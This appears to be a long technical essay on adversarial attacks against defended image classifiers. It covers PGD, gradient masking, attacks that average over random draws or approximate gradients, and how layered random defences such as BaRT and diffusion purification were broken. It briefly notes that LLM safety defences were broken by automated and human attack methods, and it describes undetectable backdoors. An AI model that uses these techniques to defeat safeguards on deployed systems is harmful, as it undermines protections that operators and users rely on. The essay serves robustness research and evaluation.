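# Whether layered defences make adaptive attacks harder to optimise

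## Attacks as optimisation problems, and two ways to make them harder

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, changes to a photograph's pixels that are too small to see cause an image classifier to put it in the wrong category. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named these inputs and reported that an adversarial example for one network often fools another, even one with a different number of layers or different training data. Researchers call this transfer.

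Researchers have since built hundreds of defended models. Some use layered defences, which combine several components that act together on one input, such as a random change to the image, a random choice among several models, and training that alters how similar the models' weaknesses are. The theory behind them is that even an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs an attack specifically for it, will face a harder search. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "harder" means.

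### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. For images, the usual limit on changes is ε, the most that any one pixel value may move. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Most work on layered defences assumes a white-box attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this attacker as knowing the whole defence, including its weights and the distribution of its random draws, but not the future draws themselves.

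*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended image classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute this for a large network (the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer), so researchers run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the name of the attack. Certified defences give a lower bound by proving a radius around an input within which, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) puts it, no viable adversarial example exists. The proofs hold against any attacker, but Croce and colleagues note that the lower bounds often fall far short of the true value.

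After a decade of work, robust accuracy is still modest. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at ε = 8/255 and found an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier. RobustBench excludes randomised models, so its table leaves out many layered defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for one randomised model, under a version of the benchmark's attack that averages over 20 random draws at each step. Because the two figures come from different attacks, the small gap between them doesn't show which model is more robust.

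### The search for an adversarial example

Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack as the reverse operation. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker looks for the change δ to the input x that raises the loss most:

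maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel. The standard way to attempt this is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, and then repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

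Each pixel moves by a step α in whichever direction raises the loss. The operator Π then projects the result back into the allowed region, which here means clipping any pixel that has moved by more than ε.

A two-pixel example shows how the attack works. A classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "cat" when the score is positive. For a cat at x = (0.5, 0.7), the score is 0.3 and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.554. The gradient of the loss is (−0.85, +0.43), with signs (−1, +1). The step size is α = 0.08, and each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.12. The first step leads to (0.42, 0.78), where the score is 0.06 and the loss is 0.664, so the classifier still answers "cat". A second full step would exceed the limit, so projection stops it at (0.38, 0.82), where the score is −0.06 and the classifier no longer answers "cat".

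In this linear case the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 3ε, so any ε above 0.1 is enough. That sum grows with the number of pixels, while the limit on each pixel stays the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples in general to this effect, in which many tiny changes add up to a large one. In its test of a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, a single signed step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

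Because deep networks are not linear, PGD could get stuck on poor local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, and proposed defending against it with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples that PGD generates during training. The conjecture does not cover defences that spoil the gradients or attackers who do without them.

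### Fewer successful inputs, or a costlier search

Mądry and colleagues asked how to train a model so that adversarial examples do not exist, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily". A defence can therefore make attacks harder by removing adversarial examples or by making them difficult to find, and much confusion about layered defences comes from switching between these two meanings of "harder".

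In the first sense of "harder", fewer successful inputs exist. Suppose that training replaces the classifier above with one that computes x₁ − 0.2x₂. The same cat now scores 0.36, and the absolute weights add up to 1.2. The worst change within ε = 0.12 therefore lowers the score by 0.144, to 0.216, and the classifier still labels the input a cat. No attack within ε can succeed on this input, with any method or amount of computing.

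In the second meaning, successful inputs still exist but take more computation to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed an example from digital signatures, which are short codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Their construction takes any vulnerable classifier and attaches to every genuine input a signature of its content. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature fails the check. An attacker can still alter the content, but must then supply a valid signature for the altered version. Such a signature exists and is short enough that adding it counts as a small change, but finding it amounts to forgery, which would take an exhaustive search or a break of the signature scheme. (The full construction also protects the checking key with an error-correcting code.)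 An attacker with unlimited computing power therefore succeeds about as often as before, but a realistic one hardly ever does.

Garg and colleagues proved that such protection is possible for some learning task, but left open whether anything similar can work for images. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proved that an efficient attack always exists when the features of an input are statistically independent and the model already errs on a constant share of inputs. The attack needs to alter only on the order of √n of the n features. Real photographs do not have independent pixels, so the theorem does not rule out computational protection for them.

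Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They accept security that rests on computation beyond current technology, as cryptography does, but don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. A tenfold increase in the time or queries an attack needs may still help a service operator deter casual abuse. But the extra time shrinks as hardware improves, and the increase should be reported in seconds or queries instead of as higher robust accuracy.

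A failed attack does not show which kind of hardness made it fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input and that no efficient test can tell apart from a robust one. The trainer keeps a key that makes those examples easy to compute. This construction is deliberately hostile, unlike ordinary defences, but it shows that no number of failed attacks can by itself prove the first kind of hardness.

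### Gradient masking

Many defences have looked hard to attack only because PGD could not get a useful gradient from them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and other methods find them with little computation.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives about the simplest possible example. Put a staircase function in front of a model,

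h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

which rounds each pixel up to the next of c levels. With c = 255 the rounding is as fine as that of an ordinary image file and the model works as before. But a staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Apply this to the two-pixel classifier with its original weights. PGD at (0.5, 0.7) gets a gradient of zero and never moves. Yet the adversarial example at (0.38, 0.82) still works, since rounding shifts the score of −0.06 by less than 0.01. An attacker who simply ignores the staircase when computing gradients finds it in the same two steps.

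Real models behave in similar ways. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, the attacker trains a substitute model on the target's answers, attacks the substitute, and relies on those attacks transferring to the target. One target had been adversarially trained with small one-step changes (ε = 0.15). Attacks at ε = 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time when they used the target's own gradients and 38.54% of the time when they used the substitute, even though the attacker with the target's gradients had strictly more information. After training with ε = 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. The weaker training had mostly hidden the adversarial examples, whereas the stronger training seems to have removed most of them, at least for changes of that size.

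Athalye and colleagues sorted the masking that follows from a defence's design into three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative (such as the staircase) or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices when they answer. The gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations before it answers, for example an optimisation loop that cleans up the image. Over so many steps the gradient shrinks towards nothing or blows up.

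Depending on the form, they replaced the component that disrupted the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing gradients (backward-pass differentiable approximation, BPDA), averaged the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation, EOT), or rewrote the problem in other variables to remove the long chain.

They then tested the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model that its designers had chosen. One defence resized and padded the image at random, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". The designers' own best attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and averaging over the random draws reduced that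 to zero. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The better one, from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

Several of the seven defences are relevant to layering because their designers also combined them with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked two of these combinations. One used thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Its reported robust accuracy was 80%, but under the new attack it had 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the designers had trained the combined model against a weak attack, the only kind that worked through the encoding, so the model never learned to withstand a strong one. A masking component can thus weaken the defence it is combined with. The other combination used PixelDefend, which replaces the image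 with a more probable one nearby. This combination was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

These are old results about old defences, but the problem has only partly gone away. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists recent cases in which masking or wrongly computed gradients inflated the reported robustness, including that of defences that clean images with diffusion models. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the staircase effect in heavily quantised networks, which store numbers at low precision to run on small devices. Attackers get around it by working on a full-precision copy. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random components or optimisation loops, which match the three forms of masking almost exactly. It does so because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much.

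### The argument for layering

That rule would exclude most layered defences, so their advocates need to argue why theirs are different. Some results have been encouraging. In the *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), an adversarially trained model with random resizing and padding in front scored 0.924 against 156 attacks and came second among 107 defences. The same kind of training without the random layer scored 0.773. But a fixed pool of attacks is an easier test than an attacker who has studied this one defence, and Athalye and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier behind the same random layer to zero.

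Advocates seldom set out the reasoning in full. It seems to need four premises:

1. The attacker must beat several components at once with the same input.
2. The gradients of those components are noisy or conflict with one another.
3. The search therefore needs more computation, or larger changes to the input.
4. No other way of attacking avoids that cost.

If all four hold, the layered defence is harder to attack than its components are separately.

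The first premise is the idea behind *MULDEF* (2018), which keeps a family of different models and draws one at random for each input, so an attacker needs an example that fools all or most of them. *What's in the box?!* (2021) goes further by training the models to have separate adversarial examples. According to the paper, a white-box attack on any single model can still succeed, and the method masks no gradients. If the models had no adversarial examples in common, no single input could fool them all, so the set as a whole would have hardness of the first kind.

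The defence in *Defending adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019) bears on the second premise. It sends the input through several channels, each scrambled with a secret key, with the stated aim of keeping usable gradients from the attacker. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) gives more direct evidence that gradients can conflict. It protects models that read both images and text by masking the parts of an image most likely to carry hidden instructions. When the researchers used gradients to attack the whole system, the gradient from the masking step conflicted with the gradient that served the attack, and the search failed.

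The third premise conflates the two meanings of "harder". An attack that needs larger changes is harder in the first sense, because once the smallest successful change exceeds ε, the allowed region contains no adversarial example. Needing more computation makes it harder only in the second sense. If PGD fails at a fixed ε, the cause could be either kind of hardness or plain masking.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, that the attacker has no better method of search. The first three describe only what happens to one method. The staircase classifier is a small counterexample, since its gradients are nearly useless to an attacker but it is trivial to bypass. In *Localize and Neutralize*, other adaptive attacks raised the success rate even though the end-to-end gradient attack had failed. The premise looks even weaker for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point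 out in *Position* that gradient search already works poorly on text and that people still find better attacks by hand. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences of language models, most of them with success rates above 90%, where the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. They relied chiefly on reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, and advised against gradient methods as too unreliable. A defence that disturbs gradients does little against attacks that don't use them. The question is more open for images, where gradient attacks have been the strongest known.

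A layered defence can fail at any of the four premises, and its components depend on different ones. Random changes to the input depend on noise in the gradient, which averaging may remove. Choosing a model at random depends on the same input not fooling most of the models. A chain of filters depends on the attacker having to pass every filter.

The term "shared gradient" has no settled meaning. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), for instance, uses "gradient similarity" and "gradient alignment", which it measures by the cosine between two models' loss gradients, averaged over a set of inputs. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposed. The paper warns that this measure gives equal weight to the many pixels that a robust model practically ignores. Here "shared gradient" means the part of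 the input gradient that the components of a defence have in common, and the average of their gradients is a first estimate of it. If two models have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1), the shared part is (3, 0), and a step along it raises both losses quickly. If the gradients are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the cosine drops from 0.8 to −0.8, the shared part is (0, 1), and a step of the same size along it raises both losses only a third as fast. Some small step raises both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

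## Randomising the input or the model

Many layered defences include a component that makes a new random choice each time the model runs, such as resizing the image by a random amount, adding noise to it, or switching off some of the network's internal units. A white-box attacker cannot predict these choices, so the same altered image has to fool the model under choices the attacker has never seen.

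### Averaging over random draws

The natural response is to attack the average draw. Let t be a random transformation of the input and f the classifier behind it. The attacker's problem becomes

maximise E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where E is the average over all possible draws of t. Nobody can compute this average exactly, but expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates its gradient from a sample, using the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, write the resulting version of PGD in roughly this form:

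xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(tⱼ(xᵢ)), y) ) )

At each step the attacker draws m transformations t₁, …, tₘ, computes a gradient through each, and moves the input along the sign of the average gradient. The same method works when the random choice lies inside the model.

The error of such an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages +1 over all draws but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 5. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If the noise is roughly normal, the sign is right 58% of the time with a single draw, 84% with an average of 25 draws, and 98% with an average of 100.

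The attacker must compute a separate gradient for every draw, so an attack with k steps and m draws per step requires k × m gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, or 4,000 gradients per image. If the defender doubles the standard deviation of the noise, the attacker needs four times as many draws for the same precision.

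### Components without a usable gradient

Averaging does not help if every draw has a gradient of zero, as with the staircase function. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with this case. Suppose that a component g prepares the input for the classifier f and has no useful derivative. The attacker runs g as usual when computing the model's answer, but puts a smooth stand-in in its place when computing the gradient. If g changes the image only slightly, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

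∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

An attacker who ignores the staircase when computing gradients is using exactly this stand-in.

Athalye and colleagues found that the stand-in should be used only to compute the gradient. When they also used it to compute the model's answer, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong.

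When g changes the image a lot, the attacker can train a neural network to imitate it and differentiate that network instead. The attack is then limited by how accurate the imitation is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares how different cleaning methods treat unaltered images. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image, so the identity is a reasonable approximation of them. Diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps, change the structure of even an unaltered image. BPDA with the identity is much less effective against them because the identity approximates them poorly, so its weaker results are not evidence that adversarial examples are rare.

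Randomised defences often contain components of this kind. When they do, an attacker has to combine the two techniques by using a stand-in within each of the m draws.

### Random defences that plain PGD breaks

Gao and colleagues tested researchers' long-held assumption that random defences at least force the attacker to use EOT. They chose five published defences that others had already broken with EOT. They took the official attack code, set the number of draws per step to one, and otherwise changed only settings such as the number of steps and the step size. Plain PGD succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of inputs, compared with 100% for each of the original attacks.

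Plain PGD also needed only 200 gradients per image against random resizing and padding, where the original attack had used 30,000 (1,000 steps with 30 draws each). Against another defence, though, both attacks took 4,000 gradients, and plain PGD did slightly worse.

An attack with many small steps already averages over draws. If PGD takes 100 small steps on the noisy pixel from above, with one draw each, about 58 go in the correct direction and 42 in the wrong one. As long as the average gradient stays about the same throughout, the pixel has about a 95% chance of ending up on the correct side of its starting point. A single step based on all 100 draws would have the correct sign 98% of the time, which is not much better for the same number of gradients.

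EOT helps when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet photographs and ran targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model should give. With 1,000 gradients per image, EOT with 10 draws at each of 100 steps succeeded 40.3% of the time, while 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded 34.8% of the time. Most published defences were far less random than that. Using EOT to break them had made them look stronger than they were, because it suggested that a simpler attack would have failed.

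### What happens when the model learns to tolerate the noise

A defender could respond by adding much more randomness, but heavy noise also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so the defender has to train it on noisy images to recover accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the protection. If the model gave the same answer under every random draw, it would have the same answers and the same adversarial examples as the undefended model.

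Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off in a small example. Each input is a single number x from one of two equally common classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1. Each class follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The best classifier predicts the sign of x. An attacker can shift x by up to ε. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance σ², which makes the input noisier and also shifts it by 1 on average. Robustness is the share of correctly classified inputs that remain correct under attack. For the undefended classifier this is Φ(1 − ε)/Φ(1), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

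The table gives the values for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1. The last column adds a different measure, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Of these, still correct under attack | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
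| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Noise raises the measured robustness from 82.2% to 85.7%. Moving the decision boundary by 1 to allow for the shift improves ordinary accuracy but removes about half of the robustness gain. A majority vote over many draws restores full accuracy but removes the entire gain.

The last column shows that the noisy classifier is right less often under attack than the undefended one. It scores better on robustness only because it already gets many of the vulnerable inputs wrong without an attack, which the robustness score then excludes. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the apparent robustness of random pre-processing in general to errors the defence introduces.

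Experiments on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, followed the same pattern. With up to six random transformations applied to each image, a model resisted many attacks before it was trained on transformed images. After training, its ordinary accuracy was above 90%, but the attack's success rate was close to 100%. With strong Gaussian noise, targeted attacks almost always failed before such training. They succeeded much more often afterwards, although the model still resisted some.

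These findings agree with *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for including it. Gao and colleagues suggest one such reason. If a task splits into independent parts, each sufficient for a good answer, choosing a part at random forces the attacker to defeat all of them, and the model doesn't have to lose accuracy.

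### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tested layered randomness in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. Their defence, BaRT, draws on 25 image transformations, including JPEG compression, noise, swirling, zooming and changes of colour. They could defeat any one of these every time when it was used alone. For each image, BaRT picks up to ten of them, sets their strength at random and applies them in random order. An attacker then needs one change to the image that works against every possible combination.

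NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that the defended network kept 36% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network. The team therefore claimed a 24-fold improvement. Targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations. However, the defence reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 76% to 65%.

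To account for the known attacks, the team used EOT with 40 draws per step, trained BPDA networks to imitate the transformations, and checked that the gradients neither vanished nor exploded. They also measured the absolute cosine similarity between the gradients at successive PGD steps. It averaged 0.28 without any transformations and 0.016 with ten, so with ten transformations successive gradients were nearly perpendicular. They took this as evidence that no single change to the image could fool the model under so many different transformations.

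But two averages of 40 draws could also be nearly orthogonal if all draws share a gradient that is small compared with the noise. In a simple model where each average is the shared gradient plus independent noise, a cosine of 0.016 means that the noise in the average has about 60 times the power of the shared gradient. Averaging about 2,500 draws would make the two equal in power. The measurement therefore doesn't show whether a common direction is absent or just hard to detect.

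Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that much of BaRT's apparent strength came from the attack's poor gradients. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the defence and trained it on Imagenette. They attacked it at ε = 16/255 with 40 steps of PGD and EOT, and varied only how the attack computed gradients through the transformations. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

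| Gradient through the transformations | Nearly complete BaRT (26 transformations) | Differentiable ones only (21) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained BPDA networks for most of them | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient where one exists, BPDA elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The trained imitations did worse than ignoring the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. In the BPDA networks, each output pixel depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, whereas cropping and rescaling a 224-pixel image can move its contents much further. The networks had trained on untouched images but, during an attack, received images already altered by other transformations. And since the gradient passes through every transformation in the chain, one bad imitation can make it inaccurate.

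Sitawarin and colleagues next tried to build the best possible defence of this type. They used only differentiable transformations, so that the attack had exact gradients, and tuned the probability and strength of each one with an automated search. The tuned defence had 89.0% accuracy without an attack. Even with exact gradients, the standard EOT attack reduced accuracy only to 70.8%. An improved attack reduced it to 6.3%.

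The improved attack differed in three ways:

- The baseline computed a loss for every draw and averaged the losses. The new attack averaged the model's raw class scores over the draws and then measured by how much the best wrong class beat the right one. This leaves out the conversion of scores into probabilities, which can flatten the gradient.
- It halved the part of the gradient that runs through the network's processing layers relative to the part that runs through its skip connections, which carry information past those layers unchanged. Other researchers had developed this trick to make adversarial examples transfer between models. It applies here because each draw acts like a slightly different model.
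- It added momentum, so that each step follows a running total of past gradients. The attack combined six such totals with different memory lengths. Draws from earlier steps thus go on contributing, at no extra cost in gradients.

The new loss and the skip-connection trick together reduced accuracy to 51%, and momentum alone to 23%.

Sitawarin and colleagues explain the success by the variance of the gradient estimates. For a smooth and convex problem, the error after T steps of noisy gradient descent is of the order

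1/T + σ/√T

where σ² bounds the variance. When the second term dominates, halving σ lets the attacker reach the same error in a quarter of the steps. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the formula is only a guide here. But among the losses and gradient tricks that they tested, the ones with lower variance also produced the stronger attacks. The tuned defence had worked mainly by slowing the search, and even the new attack needed more than a thousand steps before its success levelled off.

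The improved attack made less difference on CIFAR-10. A similarly tuned defence had 81.1% accuracy without an attack, 33.8% under the baseline attack and 29.9% under the improved one. Some of its robustness seems to be real. But ordinary adversarial training, with no randomness, achieved between 45% and 47% on the same data. On Imagenette it achieved 37.1%, against 6.3% for the random defence.

The same study combined random transformations with adversarial training. Adversarial training needs a new attack on every training image, so it depends on attacks that succeed quickly and is harder to do with a component that slows them down. Sitawarin and colleagues trained with 50 steps, five times the usual number, but this was still far too few against the random transformations. Accuracy under attack rose only from 6.3% to 8.7% on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 29.9% to 41.3%, still below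 adversarial training alone.

### Repeated tries and fixed seeds

An attacker can also exploit a random defence without any optimisation. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If the defended model classifies the input correctly with probability p on each independent try, it is right on all N tries with probability p^N. For p = 0.99 and N = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so an attacker with a 1% chance on each try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

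Fixing the random seed prevents an attacker from succeeding by resubmitting a failed input, because the model then makes the same "random" choices for every query. The fixed and random versions are equally accurate on average on a single try, but retrying the same input can lower only the random version's accuracy.

Lucas and colleagues showed this with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped the answers into votes, and calculated how often a run of votes would all be correct. On that measure, the random version fell below the fixed one at every vote size, including the 100 copies that the defence's designers used.

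This is serious for a spam or malware filter, where an attacker can easily try many times and needs only one success. It matters less if a failed attempt gets the attacker banned. An attacker who faces a fixed seed can still make small changes to the input between tries, so the gap may be smaller in practice than the formula predicts.

Some defenders have argued for the opposite standard. *Stochastic Security* (2020) treats a random defence as the deterministic classifier that results from averaging its output over all draws:

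F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

On this view, an attack succeeds only if it changes the average, and an evaluator must use enough draws to estimate that average well. Evaluations typically used between 10 and 30 draws, so some reported successes could have been due to luck. The view is reasonable for a defence that averages over many draws before it answers, but averaging also removes much of the noise that was supposed to hinder the attacker. In Gao and colleagues' example, averaging removed the last of the protection.

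If fixing the seed doesn't make a defence less robust, then its robustness didn't come from the randomness. Lucas and colleagues tested this by using PGD to attack random-seed and fixed-seed versions of three published defences. Both versions of randomised smoothing were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies, although smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee when the seed is fixed and known. A defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, behaved almost identically in both versions.

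The partial exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. The original random version had 88% accuracy under attack, compared with 67% for one fixed seed and 83% for two alternating seeds. Three seeds were enough to match the random version. So most of the measured robustness remained without randomness, but a fifth of the images depended on it.

There is also a theoretical argument that fresh randomness is unnecessary. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove that a defender can draw the random choices once, keep them, and take a majority vote over them with almost no loss of robustness. The theorem covers inputs on which the random classifier errs less than half the time, by some margin η, whatever change the attacker makes. The number of draws it requires is

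(100/η²) · log(|A|/δ)

where |A| is the number of altered images available to the attacker and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 87 million draws. The result therefore shows that fixed randomness can suffice in principle and says little about practical sizes.

Far fewer draws were enough in their experiment. They started from a defence that fills part of a network's first layer with random filters and draws new ones for each answer. They replaced it with a vote among 11 adversarially robust models, each trained with its own fixed filters. This vote had 63.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. Both versions had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that normally beats plain PGD. This suggests that the attacks were not working at full strength, so the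 comparison between the two versions is more informative than the accuracy of either.

### Searching a small slice of the input space

A defence with a fixed seed always gives the same output for the same input, so a gradient attack can be checked against exhaustive search. Lucas and colleagues do this with a subspace grid sweep. Searching all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image is infeasible, so they pick a random slice with between one and six dimensions. They test every point on a grid within the allowed distance of the original image, test an equal number of random points, and then run PGD inside the same slice. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

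They tried the method on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Other researchers had already shown that this defence masks gradients. They counted how many of the images known to be vulnerable each method found. On an undefended network, PGD found 92% of them with a single run and all of them with 10 restarts. On the defended network, PGD found 63% with a single run and 91% with 20 restarts, while the grid found 95%. The gap was wider in six-dimensional slices, where PGD with 20 restarts found 83% and the grid found 100%.

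So the defence had left many adversarial examples in place and made them harder to find using gradients. The sweep can reveal this kind of failure, but it can't prove that a defence works, because finding no adversarial examples in one slice is almost no evidence about the other dimensions.

### Diffusion purification and the value of an unknown draw

Most of the recent debate about randomness concerns diffusion purification, the type of defence that includes DiffPure. It matters for layering because it both transforms the image in a way that might remove the attacker's changes and varies that transformation every time.

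In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence would use, which attackers don't usually have. They built one version of the defence that adds noise only at the start and another that also adds noise while cleaning the image. When the attacker knew the starting noise, the first version lost almost all its robustness. The second kept a good part of its robustness until the attacker knew the later noise as well.

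This may help to explain the DiffPure result above. Lucas and colleagues describe the starting noise as the only random part of DiffPure. If their fixed seed did not also fix the later noise, the defence was still partly random, and the 67% would overstate how well it works without randomness. The 88% for the random version is also well above the figure of about 46% from later, more thorough attacks that used full gradients and EOT.

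Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, turned the comparison into a formula. The measured robustness of a random defence equals its robustness when attack and test use the same draw, plus a remainder that comes from the attacker's ignorance of the draw. They measured both parts for a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 with 86% ordinary accuracy:

- Against plain PGD with unknown draws, accuracy was 71.9%.
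- Against PGD with EOT, it was 59.3%.
- When attack and test shared the same draw, it was 23.7%.

The 23.7% that survives comes from the purifier squeezing similar images together, not from moving altered images back towards the originals. Yuezhang and Wei found that purified images ended up more than three times as far from the originals as before. With the draw fixed, however, the purifier shrinks the region around an image to about a quarter of its radius, so the attacker's change reaches the classifier at a fraction of its size. Robustness rose steadily as this compression became stronger. The compression creates hardness of the first kind, since fewer inputs within ε succeed.

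The remaining 35.6 points are harder to interpret. Yuezhang and Wei attribute them to gradient masking. They regard EOT as a kind of transfer attack because it optimises against the average draw, while the test uses one particular draw. The change EOT found had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best change for the draw used in the test. Changes optimised against two different draws had a correlation of 0.08 with each other.

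But an attacker who knows the draw is stronger than a white-box attacker as usually defined. An altered image that fools the model under one draw but not most others is a weak adversarial example for the random defence as a whole. If the draws really share few adversarial examples, an attacker who can't predict the draw can't find a better one, and the remainder is real protection under the usual threat model. The low correlations don't show whether this is the case, because even if some change works moderately well for all the draws, a change optimised for a single draw has no reason to resemble it.

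More computing power recovers part of the remainder. Liu and colleagues first attacked DiffPure with 20 steps of 10 draws, which left 56.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 48.9% with 200 steps of 20 draws, which use 20 times as many gradients. For a purifier on ImageNet, it fell from 46.9% to 35.3%. Neither series shows accuracy levelling off, so these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The same caution applies to the randomised model in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*.

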